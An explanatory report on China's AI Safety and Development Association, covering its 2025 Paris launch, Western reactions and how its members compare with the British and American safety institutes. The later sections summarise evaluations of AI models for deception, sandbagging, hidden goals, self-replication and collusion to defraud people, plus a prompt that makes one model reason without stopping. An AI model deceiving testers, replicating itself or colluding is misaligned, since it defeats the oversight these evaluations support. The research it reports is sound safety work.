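# How the West received China's AI safety institute counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association

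## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks that work on artificial intelligence. It debuted in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit, where its founders presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up since late 2023. It is a coalition of existing institutions, which keep their own identities and work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study that draws on dozens of interviews, found no sign that the association has separate staff, research teams or budget. The study describes its main function as representing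 China in international talks on AI, including talks with the other institutes. Western researchers disagree about how far such a body can be a technical partner and how far it is a diplomatic tool.

### The safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and works to reduce risks from AI. Some AISIs deal mainly with existing harms, such as privacy violations and biased systems. Others focus on catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure or a loss of human control over an advanced system. Researchers associate these catastrophic risks most with "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

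The British institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, came shortly before the American one. The prime minister announced it on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a parliamentary committee (Donelan, 2023). A week later, both governments launched their institutes at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

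The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gave the institute three functions: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The first tests were to cover four areas:

- help that a model could give to malicious actors, for instance with chemical weapons or cyber-attacks
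- harm to society
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

DSIT also said the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its tests would inform such decisions and act as an "early warning system", and CnAISDA's founding document uses a similar phrase.

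The British and American institutes, the two oldest, both dropped "safety" from their names soon after CnAISDA launched with the word in its English title. On 14 February 2025, three days after the launch, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British one the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Kyle said the work would not change. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and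 NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

By then most of the institutes belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments had declared their intention to link the institutes, and they launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) names ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. The American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the Network's first three subjects: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large models on which developers build other products), and risk assessment for advanced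 systems. The Network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

China was not among the ten. It had sent representatives to Bletchley and Seoul and signed the Bletchley declaration, but it did not join the Seoul statement on a network. Some Chinese experts took part individually in some of the San Francisco meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an early analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. People that week were asking the question in the title of Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* DigiChina collected three private guesses: Chinese bureaucracy had been slow, the organisers had wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Beijing had feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not decide between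 them, but it concluded that the lack of a Chinese institute had at least partly kept China out of technical talks and joint work.

### Eight members and one address

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organised the Paris event, an official side event of the summit. Xue Lan, the dean of the Tsinghua institute and a well-known scholar of public policy, chaired it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Beijing, sorted the founding members into the three kinds used in the table.

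| Member | Kind | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | China's leading university for science and engineering, and the network's contact point |
| Peking University | University | The other of Beijing's two most prestigious universities |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | State institute where Zeng Yi, a specialist in AI ethics and brain-inspired AI, is a professor |
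| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Develops advanced AI and holds a yearly conference with a forum on safety |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Does AI research and evaluates models for risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Research institute under Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize |
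| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Government think tank | Works for the industry ministry on AI policy, standards and safety tests |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Government think tank | Provides research and services to the industry ministry and to industry bodies |

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant, because it had played little part in international discussion of AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and has an arm that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues offer two explanations for its involvement, but have no direct evidence for either. CCID may provide the kind of administrative support it gives industry associations, or it may be in the network to argue for "development" against members who argue mostly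 for safety.

The network centres on Tsinghua, where it has its listed telephone number and address and where several of its most prominent figures are based. In February 2025, DigiChina found that the association's English-language website had a number of dead links and listed ten "experts" without stated roles, but no director. The list of members did not include two bodies with confusingly similar purposes that had opened in 2024: the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, and a group in Shanghai.

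CnAISDA's largest claim is that it represents China in dialogue and collaboration with safety institutes around the world. The claim was on its website before the launch, and Xue Lan repeated it in Paris, according to the organisers' record, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The record also asserts government support. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called the body only "semi-governmental", and Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. In July 2026, the Tsinghua institute's account of a workshop in Shanghai, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), listed the same eight members and still described CnAISDA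 as "representing China".

### A name that changes in translation

The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts "safety" before "development", omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

Translating the name into English also means choosing between "safety" and "security", because *anquan* (安全) means both and appears in the usual Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. As DigiChina observes, the intended sense is clear enough at an AI safety summit. Inside China, however, both senses are relevant, and Xi Jinping has made the balance of development and security one of his core messages. CAICT published a framework for AI security as early as 2018, before the international field of AI safety had taken its present shape. So a Western reader who takes the "safety" in CnAISDA's name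 to mean only catastrophic risk is reading it too narrowly. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" would not show in Chinese if a translator used *anquan* for both.

Singer and colleagues regard the naming choices as clearly strategic. They suggest that the English name may put safety first to stress it to foreigners, while the Chinese name puts development first, and that "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network. The second suggestion is plausible, but the first needs some caution because the organisers' own record of the launch uses "Development and Safety Association" in the headline and "Safety and Development Association" in the last paragraph. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicised the launch, wrote "Network" in her newspaper article about it. Loose translation could explain much of this variation. DigiChina also found an older website,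 online by September 2024, with the same Chinese name, yet another English name, and no person or organisation attached to it.

### The six proposals

The founders brought a document to Paris, the "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which contains six proposals. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese, and the two texts differ slightly.

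The proposal on "substantial AI risks" is the one that a safety institute might have written. It asks scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, which are things that an AI system must never do or become able to do. It also asks them to set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. Red lines were already familiar from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that Yao helps to convene. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* called for ways of testing for red lines before any model came near them, and placed the burden of proof on developers. The Chinese version of CnAISDA's proposal, however, asks only for early warning about dangerous systems and doesn't mention thresholds. The omission matters because a test can show that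 a model has crossed a threshold, while a warning can rest on anyone's judgement.

The proposal on technological safeguards, by contrast, is stronger in the Chinese text. The founders want international research networks, shared scientific plans, expert panels on global AI risks, and an exchange of research and technical tools. These proposals are close to the British programme of 2023. The English text gives the experts the task of identifying and assessing risks, and the Chinese text adds testing. The founders therefore did not reserve their stronger proposals for foreign readers.

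A proposal for "transparent and accountable" cooperation covers sharing information on standards, regulation and research among institutes, companies and governments. This is close to the British institute's third function, but it adds standards.

The initiative's preamble uses the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a stock formula of Beijing's foreign policy, and its first proposal makes the United Nations the central platform for talks on governance. Chinese officials routinely call for this. Concordia AI reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had argued for a central UN role at Davos three weeks earlier. It was less routine for the founders to give safety institutes a place beside the UN, as bodies that should foster dialogue on common risks and share good practice. The same proposal ends with a call for the world to stay informed about the most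 advanced AI systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, a point few diplomats would volunteer.

Capacity-building is standard Chinese diplomacy too. The founders urge the leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, cooperation platforms and policy exchanges, much as Ding had warned at Davos against AI as a "game for the rich". They also propose shared platforms for safety testing, but the main purpose is aid. The proposal on misuse could have come from either Chinese diplomats or a Western safety institute. The British institute's list in 2023 included disinformation and malicious use. CnAISDA's founders add the condition that international law and each country's legal system be respected, which leaves every government free to decide what counts as disinformation.

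The initiative consists almost entirely of appeals to governments, including those of the leading nations. The founders do not commit to testing a model, publishing results or meeting a deadline, whereas DSIT's 2023 paper set out what the British institute itself would do. The comparison is a little unfair because a summit declaration and a ministry's founding paper serve different purposes. Still, the initiative is evidence only of what the founders wanted to discuss, not of any technical work.

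### Who counts as a Western observer

"Western observers" here means researchers, analysts, journalists and officials who work for institutions in North America or Europe, whatever their nationality. Few of them have written about CnAISDA at any length. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest looked for possible Chinese counterparts in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A month later they wrote the article on China's absence from San Francisco. With Singer, they wrote the Carnegie paper of June 2025 and, that October, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Because Elmgren and Guest worked on all four texts, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

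Many Western researchers rely on Concordia AI's English-language newsletter to follow AI safety in China, but Concordia AI is based in Beijing and belongs to the community it describes. It has convened safety discussions in China and took part in the Paris summit. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Britain commissioned after Bletchley. Its reports are therefore used here as evidence of what happened, not as a Western reaction. They are not promotional; in its first account of CnAISDA, Concordia AI said that the body's domestic mandate, relationship with the government and ability to test AI systems were open questions.

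## What did Western observers make of it at the Paris launch?

Elmgren and Guest's October 2024 study, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, is the closest thing to a Western forecast of CnAISDA, which launched four months later. It is also a useful baseline for the reception in Paris because it records what two specialists wanted from a Chinese partner before they knew who that partner would be.

### What the specialists expected

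The two researchers used the British and American institutes as their model and identified three core functions: technical research (including tests of AI systems), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. They read English-language work on Chinese AI governance, such as Concordia AI's publications. They also searched Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou in Mandarin for two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute", and for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards and diplomacy. They then ran similar searches on Chinese government websites. They listed a body if it performed at least one of the functions and either belonged to the government or had close links to it, which ruled out most university groups and companies.

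The table sets their judgements beside CnAISDA's later membership.

| Body | Elmgren and Guest's view in 2024 | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Promising partner on evaluations | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Promising partner on technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Yes |
| BAAI | Promising partner on international cooperation | Yes |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Promising partner on international cooperation | Yes, through Tsinghua University |
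| TC260, a committee of China's national standards body | Promising partner on standards | No |
| TC28/SC42 and CESA, two other standards groups | Possible partners later, but with too little relevant work so far | No |
| Peng Cheng Lab, a state research laboratory | Less suitable because of close links to the military | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Undesirable because of its central role in censorship | No |
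| New city-level bodies in Beijing and Shanghai | Perhaps hoping for recognition as the national institute | No |
| Chinese AI Safety Network, announced by Zeng Yi | Doubtful as a centre of safety work | No |

Four of the five recommended bodies ended up in CnAISDA, while the military-linked laboratory and the censor, the Cyberspace Administration, stayed out. In August 2025 IAPS added a note to the study saying that it describes most of CnAISDA's members, though CCID was not on the 2024 list. Foreigners could talk to the members fairly easily, but the founders need not have chosen them to please foreigners, since several were the obvious candidates anyway. The absence of the Cyberspace Administration matters more, because it was the body most able to keep a dangerous product off the market. Elmgren and Guest thought it would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model over safety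 concerns.

Elmgren and Guest advised foreign institutes to choose a partner by subject, such as CAICT for evaluations or TC260 for standards, and to work only with the people there who had worked on AI safety. They warned that some cooperation might do more harm than good. One difficulty was that the Chinese bodies' definition of safety included political and moral content. BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, checked whether a model would help with cyberattacks or disclose private information, but also whether it produced content "harmful to the national image" or slandered the Chinese Communist Party. CAICT's platform tested for "public order and morality" as well as for gender bias and violence. A Western institute could compare methods with these bodies on cyberattacks, but hardly on slander of the Party.

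In November, as the International Network met in San Francisco, Elmgren and Guest went further in an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They wrote that a Chinese institute might come from "stitching together a consortium" of existing bodies. They considered Andrew Yao, who had publicly called for a Chinese institute that July, the natural choice to lead it, and named Xue Lan among the other candidates. This was a good forecast, since CnAISDA is a consortium and both men spoke for it in Paris.

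Elmgren and Guest also saw three obstacles. Beijing and Shanghai each had a new local body with national ambitions, and the one in Beijing had shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute for a meeting. China might not want to be seen copying an Anglo-American idea. It might also set up an institute and then be excluded from the international group of institutes. The association is a network of equals with its own name, which partly solves the first two problems. Elmgren and Guest expected a single institute to make clear to foreigners which Chinese body had authority, manage competing interests at home and have a regular route to the party leadership. The association has no staff of its own, so it is poorly placed to do any of this.

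### A first reading from Stanford

Caroline Meinhardt and Graham Webster had little more than a website and an event listing to work with when they wrote their DigiChina analysis of 6 February 2025. They concluded that CnAISDA "appears to be China's answer to the AISI", but saw no clear sign that it was a formal government office and could not tell whether it would have a secretariat.

CnAISDA's website had no Chinese version. Elmgren and Guest had cited an English-only website as a reason to doubt that Zeng Yi's network was a real centre of safety work in China. The same doubt applies to CnAISDA, since a body that mainly coordinated Chinese researchers would presumably address them in Chinese. Meinhardt and Webster were less critical and took CnAISDA as a sign that China still wanted to take part in international safety talks. They thought it might lead to membership of the International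 Network.

DigiChina had heard three guesses about why China had been absent earlier, and a new Chinese body could remove only the first, slow bureaucracy. The existing members would still have to decide whether to invite China. DigiChina expected opposition to Chinese participation to persist, especially because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its V3 and R1 models, which had heightened the sense of competition.

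### Who came to the launch

The launch event on 11 February was titled "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, which helped to organise it, reported more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations at the venue and an online audience of more than 140,000. Most of the outlets it lists as broadcasting the event are Chinese. It says the Western participants included the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. It names no foreign safety institute as a participant, although its list may be incomplete.

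Several of the Chinese talks covered development at least as much as safety. Hu Guodong, who directs an AI evaluation laboratory under the industry ministry, described uses of AI in farming, industry and health care. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, set out five levels on the way to artificial general intelligence and called for safety strategies for models, individuals and nations. Wei Liang of CAICT mentioned a safety benchmark for large models, which was the closest any of them came to the work of an AI safety institute. According to the organisers' summaries, none of the talks set out a research plan for CnAISDA.

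The organisers' record names two Western speakers and paraphrases their remarks. Duncan Cass-Beggs directs a programme on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He argued that the United Nations could do much for AI development, but that addressing extreme risks, such as loss of control over frontier AI, depended more on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology. He thought a global network of safety institutes would be key. He was politely disagreeing with his hosts, whose initiative made the UN the central platform for governance talks.

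Max Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He said that companies and governments were pursuing artificial general intelligence without enough research on how to control it. He wanted powerful systems to meet safety standards before deployment, as new drugs and nuclear plants must. He also objected to treating AI as a contest between countries.

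According to the organisers, neither man gave an opinion of CnAISDA itself, and both made general arguments that would have suited any audience at the summit. Their attendance suggests that some Western safety advocates wanted to talk to the Chinese founders, but we can't tell from it whether they thought the new body could do the work of an AI safety institute.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu Ying had introduced the body to a largely different audience the day before, at a forum the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the summit. Her panel included Alondra Nelson, a former AI policy adviser in the Biden administration, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. When someone asked why China had no AI safety institute, she answered that the new network was equivalent to one and had government support, according to *Fu Ying’s Remarks on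 AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. She said China had preferred a network because many ministries, institutions and companies worked on AI safety and all should be able to take part.

The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose writer attended several side events in Paris, suggested less flatteringly that the loose form might reflect a lack of unified leadership among Chinese research institutions and a government that had not settled on its approach. The two explanations are compatible, since inviting everyone also avoids having to choose among them.

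The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports the panel's sharper moments. Fu thanked Bengio for a "very, very long" report, about 400 pages in Chinese, which she had not finished. She also made a dig at the name "AI Safety Institute", saying there were already many institutes and that China's choice of "network" stressed collaboration. Tsinghua's account leaves out the jokes and says the report received much attention in China.

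Their substantive disagreement was about open-source AI, meaning systems whose developers publish enough of the technology for others to inspect and adapt. Fu argued that openness gives people a better chance of finding and fixing problems, and that the secrecy of the technology giants "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that openness also gives criminals access to the technology. The BBC reported that he conceded safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose code is not public.

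Fu (2025) returned to the exchange in her own article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She reported both Bengio's objection and his concession, so the two sides' accounts agree on what he said. She also accepted that open source carries risks, but the two still disagreed about how to weigh them against the benefits. Openness helps honest researchers find a model's flaws and also helps criminals use the model, and neither speaker, in any of the accounts, offered evidence on which effect is larger. Fu was also defending her country's industry, since, as she noted, Chinese companies mostly favour open-source development.

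The rest of her message was gloomier. She described tension between China and the United States as a third level of concern about AI safety, alongside the risks of today's applications and of future systems, and blamed that tension on American efforts to block China's technological progress. She warned that if the two countries used advanced AI against each other, the machines were more likely to win. Her remarks were probably both a sincere plea for cooperation and a complaint about export controls, and a Western listener could take them as either.

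### A summit that had moved on from safety

The founders had modelled their claim on the British and American institutes, but the British and American governments were the two that stood apart in Paris. On the day of the launch, the American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". Vance also accused some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and promised to "block such efforts full stop", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. These passages do not mention CnAISDA, but they made it hard for an American official to welcome it.

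China signed the summit's closing statement, while Britain and the United States refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories and stressed that the two governments had different reasons for refusing. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address hard questions of national security. A British minister denied that Britain was siding with Washington, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Britain had lost interest in AI risks, even though the government removed "safety" from its institute's name three days later.

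The American objection was more relevant to CnAISDA. Washington reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, and CnAISDA's own initiative had "inclusive development" in its title.

DeepSeek's success both helped and hindered the new body. Xue Lan told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025), that it strengthened China's role at the summit. It also made a Chinese partner harder to ignore for anyone worried about frontier AI, because risks addressed only by Western laboratories would remain in China. But it gave Western governments a stronger reason to regard China as a rival, which was why DigiChina expected resistance.

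The Chinese side was suspicious too. Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese delegation saw the existing network of institutes as an American attempt to standardise model testing within the West and leave China out. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond by building a rival system of standards, and they saw CnAISDA's reception abroad as a test of whether the two sides could still share one.

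### Very little coverage

Western news organisations mostly missed the launch. The BBC's report focused on the quarrel between Fu and Bengio and mentioned the body, calling it the "AI Development and Safety Network". Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* retold the BBC's story and described "the AI Safety Institute" as an international body, although the name belonged to separate national institutes. MLex, a news service for regulatory specialists, covered the six proposals. Chinese state media reported the launch extensively, according to Concordia AI. The state broadcaster CGTN included the CnAISDA panel in its summit report, *Paris AI Summit* (ap Dafydd, 2025), which said that many experts there seemed to agree on the need for cooperation and transparency.

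Geopolitechs published one of the few early assessments of CnAISDA itself. It described the association as a loose network without a secretariat, questioned whether it would be significant unless it acquired an agenda and resources, and said it was unlikely to test models in the short term. However, much of the piece relays the impressions of Chinese attendees, so it is doubtful that it counts as a Western reaction.

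We found no detailed assessment by a named Western safety researcher from between the launch and the end of May 2025, though a fuller search might find one. In June, Singer, Elmgren and Guest still noted in a Carnegie Endowment study how little had been publicly reported about CnAISDA. This silence is weak evidence of hostility, because most Western researchers had no published CnAISDA research, budget or named director to judge, and reporters had larger stories to cover at the summit.

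## Can it do the technical work of a safety institute?

Singer and two colleagues gave the first detailed Western answer in a Carnegie study published on 16 June 2025. They conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. They found that CnAISDA, unlike the British and American institutes, does not test frontier models itself.

They saw "few signs" that the association was taking on work inside China. It was only four months old and might have been slow to start, so this alone proves little. Better evidence is that the founders set it up without staff or a budget. Testing advanced models takes specialists, computing power and some arrangement with the companies that build them, which the association can provide only through its members.

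In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set economic and social goals for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Many people took this as a hint that China would found an institute to test frontier models, according to AI Frontiers. The same three researchers wrote there in October 2025 that the association was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

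### Comparison with the British and American institutes

The table shows the position in 2026, except that the latest explicit statement on CnAISDA's staff and budget dates from October 2025.

| | CnAISDA | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Network of eight existing institutions, with an unclear relationship to the government | Part of Britain's technology ministry | Part of NIST, in the US Commerce Department |
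| Staff | None of its own | Over 100 | Less than a third of the British number |
| Budget | None of its own | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Model testing | None of its own, though three members test models | Yes, including unreleased models | Yes, including unreleased models |
| Access to developers | No known agreement | Voluntary | Voluntary, through signed agreements |

Singer and colleagues reported that Britain's institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. By September 2026 the budget had grown to about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and in October the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Staff counts differ slightly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York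 Times, gives roughly 100 employees in all, but the AI Security Institute counts more than 100 technical staff, excluding its policy and operations teams.

The American institute, CAISI, is much smaller than the British one, which has more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By October it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

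Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The agreements are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. A safety institute can therefore do serious testing on a small budget if developers cooperate.

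CAISI also relies on outside organizations for some of its technical work, as CnAISDA would have to. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the institute. The test has 600 questions on work that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale keeps them private so that models cannot learn them in training. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied much of the labour. CnAISDA could work with Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT in the same way, but we found no example of the association commissioning a test from a member.

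Neither Western institute can compel a company to hand over a model. UK AISI has no regulatory power and doesn't learn how companies train their leading systems, according to The Star. But in April 2026 it became the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. CnAISDA also lacks legal power, so the larger difference is its access to models. We found no report of any developer, Chinese or foreign, giving the association a model to test before release.

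CAISI also sets a lower standard than it did when CnAISDA launched. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In November an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that CAISI had no permanent head and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI can still test models, but foreign researchers now learn much less from its work.

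### The networks in Canada, France and India

Canada, France and India, like China, divided the mandate of a safety institute among several existing organisations, as Singer and colleagues point out. Canada and France are founding members of the International Network, so the other governments evidently did not insist on a single agency. If being a network meant that CnAISDA was not a real institute, the same would be true of these countries' institutes.

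The Chinese founders stayed closer to the original British idea of what a safety institute should focus on than some of these newer institutes did. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control, while CnAISDA's founding document mentions catastrophic and existential risks.

However, the comparison does not show that CnAISDA can do the work. A network still needs someone to assign tasks and pay for them, but CnAISDA's members answer to different superiors, including the industry ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. We found no published division of labour among the eight. According to AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has publicly confirmed that the association has government backing. That settles a question left open at the launch,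 but government backing does not by itself make any member responsible for testing models.

### What the members test

CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI already evaluate models. CnAISDA's website lists senior people from two of them, Wei Kai of CAICT and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, among the association's leaders. The three organisations' tests range from checking models' political content to checking whether they help with chemical weapons. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear.

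Elmgren and Guest's IAPS study reports that a benchmark on Fangsheng, CAICT's evaluation platform, apparently checks whether a model makes "appeals for rights". They connected this with the fear that AI might one day take over from humans. It is a weak test of that danger, since a chatbot can ask for rights because it was trained on science fiction, and a system able to escape human control might not do so.

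More recent CAICT work looks at what models do with computer code. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, summarised it in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 CAICT graded 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated two "high risk", nine "medium risk", three "low risk" and one "controllable risk". It also reported a "200% surge" in how often one Chinese reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers) produced harmful content under attack.

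Ding found these tests intriguing but noted that CAICT had anonymised most of the results. This makes them less useful to outsiders. UK AISI could not rerun a test on an unnamed model, and customers who wanted to avoid the two models in the highest risk class could not identify them. CAICT is presumably discreet because it recruits companies for its tests through the industry alliance it leads. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private, so the two differ in how much they disclose.

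Some of CAICT's work has no close Western equivalent. In a joint test of DeepSeek's R1, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning processes, which they called a new type of content security risk. "Content security" in China includes political control of what people can read. A Western institute might also study a model's hidden reasoning, but its purpose would be to learn whether the model was deceiving its testers.

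Peking University, another member, has contributed a more conventional security finding, whose importance does not depend on political judgement. Its researchers found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree, or even random characters, could make R1 reason without stopping. Such a flaw could waste a company's computing power.

For 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme's five categories cover the safety of models themselves, applications such as AI smartphones, and the infrastructure that supports them. We found no results from this round. The founding paper of Britain's institute, by contrast, ruled out certifying any system as safe. Certificates give companies a reason to take part, but they also put CAICT in the awkward position of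 both examining and promoting the same industry.

BAAI also tests models, on its FlagEval platform, but Elmgren and Guest thought it had done more for AI safety by bringing foreign and Chinese scientists together. Shanghai AI Lab already had the stronger technical record before CnAISDA existed. Its OpenCompass platform is widely used, and its SALAD-Bench test covers toxic language and manipulation as well as help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

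### The Shanghai AI Lab evaluations

The most important evidence that a CnAISDA member can do this work appeared in July 2025. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied it to nine American models, eight Chinese and one French. The report names only Shanghai AI Lab as an institutional author, but the lab later thanked Concordia AI for collaborating on the work.

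The laboratory first asks where someone would deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible. The ability to write attack code, for instance, is more dangerous in an agent connected to the internet than in an isolated one. The laboratory then sets two thresholds for each risk, a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. Below the yellow line, a developer may release the model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

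| Risk area | What the laboratory tested, for example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text, and carrying out an attack unaided | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Correcting errors in laboratory procedures, and answering questions on hazardous substances | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
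| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly in a test | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the set goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines without human supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents jointly defrauding people | No zone assigned |

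None of the models crossed a red line, but the laboratory found that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models. It said it would need to study possible threats in more detail before it could make stronger claims about biological and chemical risks.

The risks chosen are close to those that DSIT listed for the British institute in 2023. The laboratory used its own software, OpenCompass, for most of its tests of general ability, but it also used Inspect, an evaluation program from UK AISI that suits tests in which a model uses tools over many steps. Anyone can download Inspect for free, so its use in Shanghai is no evidence of contact between the two institutions. But using the same program makes it easier for British researchers to understand how the Chinese tests ran and to repeat them.

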